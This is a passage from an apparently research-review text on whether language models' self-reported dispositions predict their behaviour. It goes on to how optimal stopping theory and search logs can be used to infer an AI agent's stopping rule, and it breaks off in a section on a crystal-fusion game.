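Researchers already knew that models' scores on human personality tests predicted their behaviour poorly, but not why. Models might be unable to describe themselves, or the tests might contain the wrong questions because they were written for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to rule out the second explanation by writing 300 items about things that language models do. In 240 of them, the model gives a rating from 1 to 5 to a statement such as "I provide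 more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses.

Contreras gave every item to 25 models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered each item 30 times, always in a new conversation. The answers to the 240 statements fell into five groups, and Contreras kept the 100 statements that belonged clearly to one of them:

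- responsiveness (adapting to the user, structuring answers, engaging with the topic);
- deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgement);
- guardedness (caution, and refusing ambiguous requests);
- boldness (original, confident and opinionated answers);
- verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help).

The resulting scales look highly reliable by the usual standards. Their alphas are all at least .93, and scores from the first 15 runs correlate at .965 or more with scores from the last 15.

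Contreras measured the models' behaviour using 20 ordinary user requests. One asks for restaurant recommendations, which lets a model be opinionated without requiring it to be. Each model answered each request five times, for a total of 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these for all five traits. Three language models rated the full set, except for responses from their own developers' models.

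Across the 25 models, the correlation between self-report and human ratings averaged .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Some mismatches were large. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average for guardedness, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above. Claude Opus 4.6's answers put it far below average on the same trait, and people rated it slightly above.

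Simple counts gave much the same result. Self-reported verbosity correlated at only .12 with the number of words in a model's responses, while human ratings of verbosity correlated with that count at .44. Rater error alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

### How high could the correlation have been?

Even so, a low correlation can come from unreliable ratings. Contreras's raters often disagreed about individual responses, and if their ratings had been random, no questionnaire could have predicted them. Interpreting the .09 correlation requires knowing the highest correlation these ratings would have allowed.

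Suppose that every score is a true value plus a random error, and that the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other. On average, the errors leave the covariance between two measures unchanged, but they increase the variance of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the errors shrink it. Reliability is the share of a measure's variance that comes from true differences, which gives

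observed correlation = true correlation × √(rₓₓ × rᵧᵧ),

where rₓₓ is the reliability of the questionnaire and rᵧᵧ that of the criterion. The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the square root is the highest correlation a researcher can expect to observe. Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true one. (The limit that Lin describes is the same formula with a perfectly reliable criterion.)

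Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by randomly splitting each model's ratings (typically 37) into two halves and correlating the halves' averages across the 25 models. Contreras repeated this for 1,000 random splits. Half the ratings give a noisier average than all of them, so a correlation of h between the halves implies a reliability of 2h/(1 + h) for the full set. For example, halves that correlate at .45 imply a reliability of .62.

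The reliabilities of the ratings ranged from .31 to .62. The ceiling on the correlation between questionnaire scores and ratings is √(.975 × .62), or about .78, for guardedness and √(.965 × .31), or about .55, for deference. Nearly all of the limit comes from the ratings, because the questionnaire scores are so repeatable.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings (95% interval) | Reliability of ratings | Ceiling | Corrected correlation |
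|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .47 | .68 | .26 |
| Deference | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .31 | .55 | −.18 |
| Guardedness | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | .62 | .78 | −.18 |
| Boldness | .10 (−.33 to .47) | .50 | .70 | .14 |
| Verbosity | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .31 | .56 | .71 |

These ceilings make the null result informative. If the ratings' reliability had been .01, the ceiling would have been about .10, and a correlation of .09 would have been almost as high as possible. The actual ceilings were .55 to .78. The ratings also agreed with the language models' ratings at an average of .51, which could not have happened if they were random.

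Self-report failed most clearly on guardedness, where it didn't predict people's ratings even though those ratings were the most reliable. Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of .40 is 71% of the ceiling, but the interval includes zero.

With only 25 models, the results for single traits are uncertain. The interval for responsiveness reaches .46, or about .67 after correction, so a substantial link remains possible. The average across traits is much more precise. Dividing its upper limit of .18 by the average ceiling of about .65 gives roughly .28, which is still weak. But several models come from the same developers and resemble one another, so even the interval for the average may be too narrow.

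The correction also deals only with random error and can't show whether the ratings measured the right thing. People rated every response for all five traits, so some of the guardedness ratings come from requests that gave a model little reason for caution. When Contreras used only the four requests aimed at each trait, the average correlation was .01, but this figure is based on very few ratings.

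The choice of rater can matter too. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at .53 with language models' ratings and at .18 with people's ratings. The difference was only just significant (p = .04) and comes from a single test. Still, a researcher who used only language models as raters might have concluded that the responsiveness scale worked.

Self-reports were also inconsistent across question formats. The 60 situational items covered the same 12 topics as the 240 statements, but the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07.

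### Turning statements into dilemmas

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tied the behaviour more closely to the questionnaire. They started with 260 statements from tests that measure empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness in people, and kept the 155 that they could reword as advice. For example, "When I am upset at someone, I try to put myself in his shoes" became a recommendation to do this when upset at someone.

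Taubenfeld and colleagues then used a language model to write 16 situational judgement tests for each statement. Each test is a short request for advice from a user who must choose between two actions, one that fits the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every test, and a single objection removed it, which left 2,262 tests. To see whether the checkers were paying attention, the researchers shuffled the statements for 100 tests so that the statements no longer matched the tests, and the rejection rate rose from 8% to 87%.

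The 25 models were mostly from 2025 or earlier and included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered every request 20 times in its own words, in at most two sentences, and had to recommend one of the two actions. Another model classified the answers. A model's behavioural score for a trait is the share of its answers that recommended the action expressing that trait. For the self-report score, the models rated their agreement with the statements from 1 to 7.

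Taubenfeld and colleagues limited the main comparison to dilemmas on which fewer than 70% of people agreed. A model that generally favours seeing the other person's side may sensibly advise against it when that person is plainly in the wrong, and this wouldn't make its self-description false.

All 25 models scored below the midpoint for impulsiveness on the questionnaire, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This contrast is hard to interpret because the two midpoints aren't equivalent. How often a model recommends the impulsive action depends partly on how tempting the writer made it. The models' rankings are better evidence, since every model faced the same dilemmas. Within each trait, the models' ranking on the questionnaire often didn't match their ranking in behaviour. Models also didn't reliably follow the statements they agreed with most, and for several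 traits the relationship between agreement and behaviour was negative. Taubenfeld and colleagues plot these results but give no overall correlation in the text to compare with Contreras's .09.

The models' questionnaire scores didn't predict their advice, and random variation in the advice can't explain why. Even when people were evenly divided on a dilemma, a model's 20 answers to it agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average.

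One of the dilemmas is close to a stopping problem. A flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't yet checked their savings or work schedule. Everyone in the human sample preferred to check first and probably miss the deal, while Grok 4 recommended booking at once. The main comparison excludes this dilemma because people agreed about it. However, a model could advise a user to book immediately and still compare a dozen hotels when it does the booking itself.

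### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that these results don't show that asking models about themselves is pointless. Some of the same researchers had reported in 2025 that models' personality scores failed to predict their choices. The 2026 paper points out two features of such work that make a link hard to find. Most researchers use the Big Five, whose broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with specific behaviours even in people. They also tend to give the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, so the model has no access to its earlier answers when it acts.

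Their alternative to the Big Five comes from the theory of planned behaviour, in which a person's intention to do something is the closest predictor of whether they do it. The intention depends on the person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they feel and the control they think they have. Questions based on the theory name a particular action and its context. One item for a card game reads "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully", whereas a broad item might only describe the respondent as cautious. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behaviour at about .47.

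Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models from 2025 or earlier on four tasks:

- In the card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some bring rewards and others penalties.
- In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, sees someone else's conflicting opinion and answers again.
- In the honesty task, it answers factual questions, states its confidence and later states it again.
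- In the implicit bias task, it takes a text version of a test for stereotyped associations.

Each specific questionnaire had two versions for opposite policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains in the card game. Kocielnik and colleagues never told the models to act consistently with their answers. They used 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and general instructions, so each model produced about 54 pairs of self-report and behaviour per task. They calculated the correlation between the two within each model, then averaged across models.

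When the questionnaire and the task shared a conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted what the model did. The correlations for the honesty, sycophancy and card tasks averaged .40, which is within the range found in people. For each of these tasks, the highest correlation with any Big Five trait was only .06 or .07. Only one of the 88 combinations of model, task and trait gave a significant correlation in the expected direction.

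Narrower wording explains only part of this advantage. The specific questions also describe a policy for the task that follows, and they remain in the model's context when it acts. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore ran the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations with matching settings. The last column of the table below shows how closely a model's behaviour in one kind of session tracked its behaviour in the other.

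| Task and measure | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate, with personas | Stability of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, attitude | .67 | .53 | .38 | .45 |
| Card game, intention | .22 | .12 | No clear change | .41 |
| Sycophancy, intention | .47 | −.07 | .09 | −.02 |
| Implicit bias, intention | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 | .98 |

The link between the models' answers and their behaviour disappeared for sycophancy because the questionnaire was acting as an instruction. With no questionnaire, the models gave way to the other person's opinion 55% of the time. They never did so after the questionnaire about independent judgement, and did so 43% of the time after the one about deferring when uncertain. In the card game, they turned over an average of 8.9 cards with no questionnaire, 8.1 after the loss-averse version and 18.9 after the gain-seeking one.

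Even a Big Five questionnaire, which has nothing to do with cards, raised the average to 13.2. It also cut the rate of giving way in the sycophancy task to 17%. Asking a model about itself just before a task may therefore change the behaviour the task is meant to measure.

For honesty, most of the link between models' answers about themselves and their behaviour remained in separate conversations, but a few models account for much of it. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of .86 to .97, while seven of the other eight models had correlations of .15 or below. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

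The implicit bias result also survived, but in reverse, as stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped responses. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this, because the same reversal sometimes appears in people and the test targets associations outside deliberate control. The relationship is predictable, but a user who believed the model's answer would be misled.

The last comparison used 30 persona prompts instead of changes in temperature, seed and instructions. The personas made self-reports more repeatable across conversations and, in half of the combinations of model and task, more varied. But they didn't restore the positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lost it in separate conversations, and the link for honesty became weaker. By analogy, a model told to play a perfectionist shopper might give perfectionist answers every time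 without looking at any more products.

Kocielnik and colleagues' reply to the sceptics therefore succeeds in part. Self-reports can predict behaviour when the questions are specific, but for most models only while the answers remain in the context. They also asked whether one model's behaviour changes along with its answers as the prompt and settings change, whereas Contreras, and separately Taubenfeld and colleagues, mainly asked whether a model with a higher score behaves differently from one with a lower score.

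They do suggest that self-reports could help people choose between models, but they have little evidence for this. They tested seven pairings of a task with a specific measure. Models with higher average scores behaved significantly more in line with those scores in only one pairing, intention in the card game. With 11 models, the test had little power to detect such differences.

### "The best option" and "at least ten listings"

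A researcher might ask a shopping agent whether it agrees with the statements "I look for the best option" and "I will open at least ten listings before choosing".

The first is a broad self-description, like a Big Five item or one of Contreras's statements, and the evidence gives little reason to expect it to predict search depth. It also states the goal of maximising without mentioning a strategy. An agent could agree with it and then, without contradicting itself, take the top-rated listing, as Vera did with her washing machine. Human results are consistent with this. In the card experiment, students' answers about searching for alternatives predicted their draws better than their answers about high standards did.

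The second statement specifies the action, the number and the moment of choice. The evidence supports using it to make a modest prediction, provided that the statement is still in the conversation when the agent shops. The most similar task is the card game, in which the model has to decide when to stop turning over cards, and the correlation there was .22. The relationship remained when Kocielnik and colleagues compared matched pairs of conversations, one for each policy. The more strongly a model favoured gain-seeking over loss-averse play, the more extra cards it turned over (.46). In the same comparison, the sycophancy correlation fell to about zero.

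The card game correlation was only .12 in separate conversations, so an agent's statement in one conversation that it will open ten listings would be a poor guide to what it does in another. Turning over a card also differs from opening a listing, because a card wins or loses points, while a listing only adds an option to compare. Kocielnik and colleagues caution that longer tasks with tools may produce different behaviour.

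Suppose an agent agrees that it will open at least ten listings and then opens ten, while a second copy, which nobody has questioned, opens three. The first copy's statement may have acted as an instruction rather than reflecting accurate self-knowledge. Measuring how the agent shops for ordinary users therefore requires the count from the unquestioned copy.

A fair test would therefore put the question in one set of conversations and count listings in another, for many models and many searches. The number of searches matters because search depth, as a criterion, has a reliability of its own. If a single search has a reliability r, the average of k comparable searches has a reliability of

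kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

If a single search per model measures search depth with a reliability of r = .20, even a perfect questionnaire would be expected to correlate with that measure at no more than about .45. Averaging ten searches per model raises the reliability to .71 and the maximum expected correlation to about .85, so a correlation near zero would be strong evidence against the questionnaire.

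## How can a stopping rule be inferred from behaviour?

The number of listings an agent opens measures its search depth, but different stopping rules can produce the same number. An agent that stops after viewing three hotel rooms may do so because searching takes too much effort, because it expects to find nothing better, or because it found an excellent room early. To distinguish these cases, researchers work out when the agent should stop, then change the conditions and see how its behaviour changes.

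### When another look stops being worth its cost

Suppose an agent scores hotel rooms from 0 to 100, and opening a listing takes time and effort equivalent to c points. The agent can go back to any room it has already opened, which economists call free recall. If the best room so far is worth y and the next one is worth X, the agent gains X − y if the new room is better and nothing if it is worse, because it can keep the old one. The expected gain from opening one more listing is therefore E[max(X − y, 0)], where E is the average over the possible values of X.

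The gain shrinks as y rises, because a good room is harder to beat. At some value z, it equals the cost:

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c.

This z is the reservation value. An agent should look again if its best room is worth less than z and stop if that room is worth more.

The equation covers only one further look, but Dean shows in *Bounded Rationality Lecture 1*, a set of economics lecture slides, that this is enough even when many rooms remain. The proof works backwards from the end. With one room left, the rule is plainly right. With two left and the best room so far below z, the next look is worthwhile on its own, so the agent should take it. If the best room is above z, the next look could be worthwhile only if it led to a worthwhile look after that. But the best room so far can't get worse, so it will still be above z, and the later look won't be worthwhile either. The same reasoning extends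 to three or more rooms.

The reservation value doesn't depend on how many options are left. It falls when searching costs more, and it generally rises when the options vary more, because a wider spread makes an excellent option more likely.

If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and M, the equation has a simple solution. The next room beats z with probability (M − z)/M, and when it does, it beats it by (M − z)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives

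(M − z)² / 2M = c, so z = M − √(2Mc).

If values range from 0 to 100 and each look has a cost of 2, the stopping threshold z is 100 − √400, or 80. One room in five is worth at least 80, so the search takes five looks on average if the rooms don't run out. If the cost rises to 8, z falls to 60 and the average falls to two and a half looks.

An agent that follows this rule takes the first room worth at least 80, as would a satisficer with an aspiration level of 80. But the agent may instead want the best result after search costs, and have calculated that it should stop at 80. Taking a good-enough option is therefore no evidence of a satisficing disposition. Opening every listing is equally weak evidence of a maximising one, because when looks are free, the reservation value is 100 and any agent should keep going.

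### Options that differ and options that disappear

In practice, options usually differ even before the agent opens them. For example, a boutique hotel's quality is less predictable than a chain hotel's. In the economist Martin Weitzman's 1979 solution to this version of the problem, each option i has a reservation value zᵢ, calculated from the cost of opening it and its range of possible values. The agent opens the options in order of zᵢ, highest first, and stops when the best value it has found exceeds the reservation value of every unopened option.

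An agent should sometimes start with an option that has a lower average value. Suppose the boutique hotel could be worth anything from 0 to 100 and the chain hotel anything from 60 to 80, with all values in each range equally likely, and each costs 2 points to check. The chain hotel has the higher average, 70 against 50, but its reservation value is only about 71, while the boutique hotel's is 80. The agent should therefore check the boutique hotel first. If that hotel turns out to be worth more than 71, which happens 29% of the time, the agent should stop there. An agent that began with the chain hotel would always have to check both, because the chain hotel can't be worth more than 80. A researcher who assumed that a sensible agent starts with the highest average would wrongly record checking the boutique hotel first as a mistake.

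The rule changes again when the agent can't return to an option it has rejected. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order and must accept or reject each one on the spot. Rejections are final, and the employer succeeds only by hiring the very best applicant. Interviews cost nothing, but the employer still has a reason to stop early, because the current applicant may be the best.

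In the classical version, the employer knows only how the applicants so far rank against one another. The best strategy is to let the first k go, then hire the next one who beats them all. With n applicants, the chance of success is

(k/n) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)).

With seven applicants, it is best to let the first two go, and the strategy succeeds 41% of the time. As the number of applicants grows, both the best fraction to let go and the chance of success approach 1/e, about 37%.

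An employer who knows the distribution of quality can do better by setting a threshold for each interview. With two applicants left, suppose the first is the best so far and better than a share x of all possible applicants. Accepting succeeds if the last applicant is worse, which has probability x. Rejecting succeeds if the last is better, with probability 1 − x. The two are equal at x = 0.5, so the threshold is the 50th percentile. With three left, accepting succeeds with probability x², since both later applicants must be worse, and a similar calculation puts the threshold at the 69th percentile. Goldstein, Suri and colleagues (2017), in *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem*, give the thresholds for up to 15 applicants:

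| Applicants left, including this one | Accept above this percentile | Chance of success at the start of a search this long |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50th | 75% |
| 3 | 69th | 68% |
| 5 | 82nd | 64% |
| 7 | 88th | 62% |
| 15 | 94th | 60% |

The optimal threshold for hiring falls as applicants run out if the employer cannot return to those already rejected, but stays constant with free recall. Without recall, an employer who rejects someone at the 85th percentile in the first of seven interviews, and on another occasion hires someone at the 72nd percentile with three left, is deciding optimally. If the same employer could call people back, the two decisions would look inconsistent. A researcher therefore has to know whether passed options stay available, and whether the agent thinks they do, before judging a stopping rule.

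### Why one stop is ambiguous

Suppose an agent opens rooms worth 50 and 58 but keeps searching, then takes one worth 65. If its threshold is constant, this search shows only that the threshold is above 58 and no higher than 65.

Even a precise estimate of the reservation value wouldn't reveal its cause. An agent may face a cost of 8 points per look, which gives a reservation value of 60. Or it may face a cost of 2 but believe that no room is worth more than 80, which gives 80 − √320, or about 62. If the rooms really run to 100, the first agent will open 2.5 rooms on average and the second 2.6, so a thousand searches under the same conditions would barely distinguish them. The first would search longer if looking cost fewer points or took less time, while the second needs to know that rooms can be worth up to 100.

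The agent may also have a fixed aspiration level in the low sixties and ignore costs. It may be allowing for the chance that the room will sell out, which makes the problem more like the secretary problem, where a rejected option cannot be recalled. Or it may have stopped by accident, or because it interpreted its instructions as a request for a quick answer.

Varying the conditions can separate some of these causes. In the invented example below, three agents have almost the same threshold when each look costs 2 points. One believes that no value exceeds 80. Another acts as if each look costs 6 points more than the researcher intends, perhaps because it dislikes long transcripts of its own searches. The third accepts anything worth 61 or more.

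| Agent | Threshold at cost 2 | Threshold at cost 8 | Threshold at cost 2, after learning that values run to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes values stop at 80 | 62 | 44 | 80 |
| Finds each look 6 points more costly | 60 | 47 | 60 |
| Has a fixed aspiration level | 61 | 61 | 61 |

Raising the cost identifies the agent with a fixed aspiration level, because the other two agents' thresholds fall. It hardly distinguishes the first two agents, but telling them the range separates them, since only the mistaken agent learns anything from it. The researcher needs to make both changes and run enough searches under each to estimate a threshold. Beliefs can also change during a search. The first agent, for example, will presumably revise its opinion when it opens a room worth 90.

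### Recording provisional choices

Many experiments record only a person's final choice, which is too little to test a theory of search. Someone who picks a $9 prize when a $14 prize was available may never have looked at the better one, or may have looked and misjudged it. Caplin, Dean and Martin point out in *Search and Satisficing*, as Caplin and Dean did in an earlier theoretical paper, that any set of final choices is compatible with satisficing if the order of search is unknown and free to vary.

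Caplin and colleagues therefore recorded people's choices while they were still deciding. Students at New York University saw lists of 10, 20 or 40 options, each a dollar prize written as a sum in words, in the style of "four plus eight minus four". The sums had either three or seven operations. Each sum took effort to work out but had a definite answer, so the researchers knew which option was best.

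Students started with a worthless option selected and could change their selection at any time for up to two minutes. The computer then picked a random moment, and students could win whatever they had selected at that moment. Because they didn't know the moment in advance, they did best by keeping the best prize found so far selected. Each switch therefore shows that a student had found a prize that seemed better, and each further switch shows that the previous prize hadn't been good enough to end the search.

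If people examine options one at a time and understand each before moving on, they should switch only to higher prizes. Of 76 students, 68 followed this pattern more closely than random clicking would explain. Caplin and colleagues then estimated a threshold for each type of list. They assumed that a student holding a prize worth v stops with a probability that rises smoothly with v and equals one half at the threshold. They counted a stop only if the student pressed the finish button before time ran out and had not selected the best prize on the list. A student who ends with the best prize may have stopped early or searched everything, so that case gives no information about the threshold.

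The same researchers also ran a standard version, in which only the final choice counted and there was no time limit. Students clicked on provisional choices there too, so it was possible to estimate thresholds for both versions:

| Prizes on the list | Short sums, random moment counts | Short sums, final choice counts | Long sums, random moment counts | Long sums, final choice counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
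| 10 | $10.17 | $10.05 | $6.34 | $8.41 |
| 20 | $11.22 | $11.73 | $8.92 | $8.39 |
| 40 | $15.15 | $16.38 | $10.07 | $10.39 |

Thresholds were lower for long sums, as the theory predicts, because long sums take more work to check. But they also rose with the length of the list, which the theory doesn't predict. The students knew the distribution of prizes, which averaged about $4. If they had been following the optimal rule in the standard version, the reservation equation implies that a threshold of $10.05 would mean checking one short sum cost them about 32 cents. In a longer list, the threshold was $16.38, which would put the cost at about 6 cents, even though the sums were of the same kind.

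Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb from everyday life, where shoppers can learn what is available from a long list. A result from the random-moment version also supports this. Later switches are less likely to count in that version, so the best threshold falls over time, but the researchers found no sign that students lowered theirs. The students seem to have satisficed much as Simon described, adjusting to some features of the task without optimising.

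The thresholds fitted between 78% and 90% of decisions in the random-moment version, compared with the 50% that random stopping would give. A rule based on time fitted badly, since students who found a high prize at once stopped quickly and those who switched often went on much longer. The researchers also tested whether students had looked at every prize but chosen wrongly because of arithmetic errors. Errors large enough to explain the final choices would have led to many more switches to worse prizes than the students made. Even then, the error model predicted that students would miss the best of 40 long sums 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

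About half of the students (53%) worked down the on-screen list from top to bottom, and they were more likely to miss the best prize when it was far down. A low prize can therefore result from either an unlucky order or a low threshold. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling the options for every search.

Recording provisional choices also changed how people searched. Averaged over all the lists, students missed the best prize 34% of the time in the standard version, 40% when the researchers added a two-minute limit, and 44% when their provisional choice at a random moment counted. The time limit explains part of the difference, and the weaker reward for continuing to search probably explains much of the rest.

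### Hiding information and logging the search

Provisional choices reveal only some of the options a person examined. If a student worked out a sum and rejected it, their choices did not record that. A researcher can record every look by hiding each value until the person clicks to see it.

Goldstein and colleagues inferred stopping rules from an online game based on the secretary problem. Players saw 7 or 15 closed boxes containing different amounts of money and opened them one at a time. They won only if they stopped immediately after opening the box with the largest amount. The website recorded every click and value, so the researchers knew what each player had seen before each decision to stop or continue, and could compare that decision with the best one available.

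The same method suits language model agents, which have to request information through tools. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) gives such agents economic tasks in which some tools only return information, such as past prices or a list of products, and another carries out the agent's decision. The sequence of tool calls is a record of the search, but it is only as detailed as the tools allow. If one call returns a page of forty hotels with prices and ratings, the log will contain one call whether the agent considers two of them or all forty. For a clean measurement, the important information about each option has to stay hidden until the agent opens that option.

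### What to calculate from the record

Besides search depth, a complete log allows four measurements, which answer different questions:

- The estimated threshold is the value at which the agent is equally likely to stop or continue. One common model sets the probability of stopping at an option worth x to 1/(1 + exp(−λ(x − τ))), where τ is the threshold and λ shows how sharply behaviour changes around it.
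- The under-search rate is the share of options below the correct threshold at which the agent stopped.
- The over-search rate is the share of options above the correct threshold at which the agent continued.
- The loss is the average result of the best rule, after search costs, minus the agent's average result.

Search depth is the easiest measure to count, but it depends on luck, which also makes it the easiest to misread. An agent with a threshold of 80 stops after one room if that room is worth 85, but may open twelve if the earlier ones are worth less than 80. Estimating the threshold removes much of this luck, but the estimate is meaningful as a score only when the researcher compares it with the best threshold for that task.

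For rooms worth 0 to 100 and looks that cost 2 points each, the loss can be worked out exactly for any threshold:

| Threshold | Average looks | Average value of the room taken | Average search cost | Result after costs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.5 | 80 | 5 | 75 | 5 |
| 80 | 5 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 95 | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| 95 | 20 | 97.5 | 40 | 57.5 | 22.5 |

Thresholds of 60 and 90 lose the same amount, though one agent searches four times as long as the other. The loss therefore shows how much a stopping rule matters, but not whether the agent searches too little or too much. The table also shows that losses grow quickly when the threshold is too high. Raising it from 90 to 95 adds only 2.5 points to the room's value but 20 to the search cost.

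A bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision. Even a perfect player who knows the distribution loses 38% of the seven-box games, sometimes by stopping before reaching the largest amount and sometimes by passing it up. Evaluators therefore have to judge under-search and over-search by what the agent could have known when it decided.

### How people stop

Goldstein and colleagues' game attracted 6,537 players, who played 48,336 times. The players didn't know how the amounts were distributed, but the distribution stayed the same from one game to the next, so they could learn it.

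In their first game, players sometimes stopped too early and sometimes searched too long. They stopped about 25% of the time at amounts below the correct threshold, and no more than about 75% of the time even at very high amounts. They won less often than the classical strategy would have, even though that strategy uses only ranks. Over the next ten games or so, their win rate rose by about 25 percentage points, to within about five points of the maximum, which is 62% for seven boxes and 60% for fifteen. Most of the improvement came early. Players first learned to search less, and their average search depth fell by about a third of a box over the first five games.

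Some early errors were unavoidable. The researchers simulated an ideal learner that had a perfect memory and knew the correct percentile thresholds, but had to learn which amounts corresponded to which percentiles. It also stopped at the wrong time in its first games, but reached the maximum win rate within seven games. A fair score would compare a newcomer, human or machine, with this learner rather than with a player who already knows the distribution.

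Previous experiments had found no evidence that people improve at such games. Goldstein and colleagues suggest this was because the earlier researchers had often told participants the distribution or prevented them from learning it, and had tested far fewer people. In the online game, improvement also appeared among people who had all played at least seven times, so better players staying longer can't fully explain it.

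Luck in one game affected when players stopped in the next. Among players who had searched too long in their first game, those who won anyway were less likely to stop in the second game, for most amounts, than those who had lost. This difference had disappeared by the fifth game. Players also stopped too early more often in a condition where nearly all the amounts were close to $100 million and the best of 15 beat the second best by only about $80,000 on average. The similar amounts shouldn't have made the game harder, because the best strategy depends only on percentiles.

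A threshold model can produce estimates even when another model fits the decisions better. Players' first decisions were fitted best by a model that ignores the amounts and gives each box a fixed chance of ending the search. The thresholds estimated for the first game rose from box to box, although the correct ones fall. This was probably an artefact of the rules, because players could stop only at the largest amount so far, and the largest of six amounts tends to be higher than the largest of two. From about the second game onwards, a model with a separate threshold for each box fitted best, and after four games the estimates for the seven-box version were close to the correct values.

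A threshold model can fit players' choices well even if the players had no threshold in mind. Most models assume that people use thresholds, but according to *Setting and Adjusting Thresholds in an Optimal Stopping Task*, researchers had not examined whether people really set them and adjust them with experience.

The players' rapid learning raises doubts about whether stopping reveals anything lasting about a person. Baumann, Schlegelmilch and von Helversen provide some evidence that it does. They estimated people's thresholds under different conditions of a search task, correlated the estimates, and found that people who were choosy in one condition tended to be choosy in another. They interpret this as a sign that the conditions had an additive effect, meaning that a change in the task moves everyone's threshold by a similar amount. For example, if one person's threshold falls from 80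 to 70, another's might fall from 65 to 55, so the first person is still choosier.

If a disposition affects when people stop, the differences between individuals should persist even as their thresholds move. The thresholds don't have to stay constant, and keeping them constant would be a mistake when costs or options change. Baumann and colleagues' result fits this pattern, but it concerns different versions of a search task, so it doesn't establish that a choosy participant also spends a long time buying shoes.

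### Litmus tests

All these comparisons need a correct threshold, which depends on how much quality an extra minute of searching must add to be worthwhile. Users who ask an agent to find a nice hotel seldom specify this. One user may prefer a quick answer and another a thorough search, so checking two hotels or twenty is not an error in itself. An experiment that specifies the trade-off between quality and time can test whether an agent is able to stop at the right point, while one that leaves it open shows only how long the agent tends to search.

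Fish and colleagues developed what they call litmus tests to measure such tendencies in language models. Each test presents a simplified decision with conflicting goals. In one, the model chooses between smaller rewards now and larger rewards later. In another, it repeatedly assigns tasks to workers and has to balance efficiency against equality. In the third, several models in a market can compete on price or keep prices high together.

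A test gives three scores. The litmus score measures how the model trades off conflicting goals, for instance how patient it is. The reliability score measures how coherent its choices are. This matters because an average of contradictory choices may look like a moderate preference. The competency score measures how well the model does on the same task, or a very similar one, when it has a single well-defined goal. If a model can't assign tasks efficiently when efficiency is the only goal, an inefficient assignment is no evidence that it values equality.

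*EconEvals* also includes ordinary ability tests in purchasing, scheduling and pricing. Over 100 rounds, the agent learns about its environment by trial and error and is scored on how close its decisions come to the best possible ones. A higher score is always better in these tests, but a patience score can be judged good or bad only once someone has decided how patient the model should be.

The models came out between May 2024 and November 2025. Newer ones generally had higher competency and reliability scores, so their litmus scores are easier to interpret. Fish and colleagues also repeated the patience test with 36 versions of the prompt and found that the wording made little difference to the litmus score. This is encouraging, but patience was the simplest of the three tests and used single questions rather than a long interaction. They also found that models with a stronger preference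 for equality were more biased towards the US Democratic Party in two evaluations, which suggests that the equality score reflects something broader than how models assign tasks.

None of the three tests involves search, but their method would also apply to it. An agent would first search at several stated costs, with a known range of values. This would show whether the agent can find roughly the right thresholds and apply them consistently. An agent that takes a room worth 70 in one search and rejects one worth 75 in the next, under identical conditions, would score lower on reliability. The agent would then search again with the same range but no stated cost.

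The agent's threshold in that second part would serve as the litmus score, and the reservation equation can convert it into an implied cost per look. For values from 0 to 100, a threshold of z implies a cost of (100 − z)²/200 points. An agent that stops at 70 behaves as if each look cost 4.5 points, and one that holds out for 90 behaves as if each look cost half a point. If the first agent had also stopped at 70 when the stated cost was half a point, the 4.5 would mean very little.

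## Do language models stop at the right time in controlled tasks?

Most language models tested in controlled tasks often stop at the wrong time, and the same model may stop too early in one task and too late in another. The clearest exception is GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that correctly decided whether a test was worth its fee in all 74 cases. The evidence comes from small games and simulated jobs, where researchers can calculate the best policy or compare the models with people.

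### Ten steps to fuse or extract

In 2024, Zhao, Vélez and Griffiths gave 210 people a game about when to stop innovating. A player has some crystals and ten steps, and at each step either extracts points from a crystal or tries to fuse two into a more valuable one. Fusing earns no points by itself. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and the new crystal is then worth w times as much as the better of the two fused.

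The best plan is to fuse for a while and then spend all the remaining steps extracting. Each fusion multiplies the expected value of the best crystal by 1 + g, where g = p(w − 1), but it uses up a step. With m steps left and a best crystal worth r points, extracting from now on earns mr. Fusing once more and then extracting earns (m − 1)(1 + g)r on average. Another fusion is therefore worthwhile as long as

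m ≥ 1 + 1/g.

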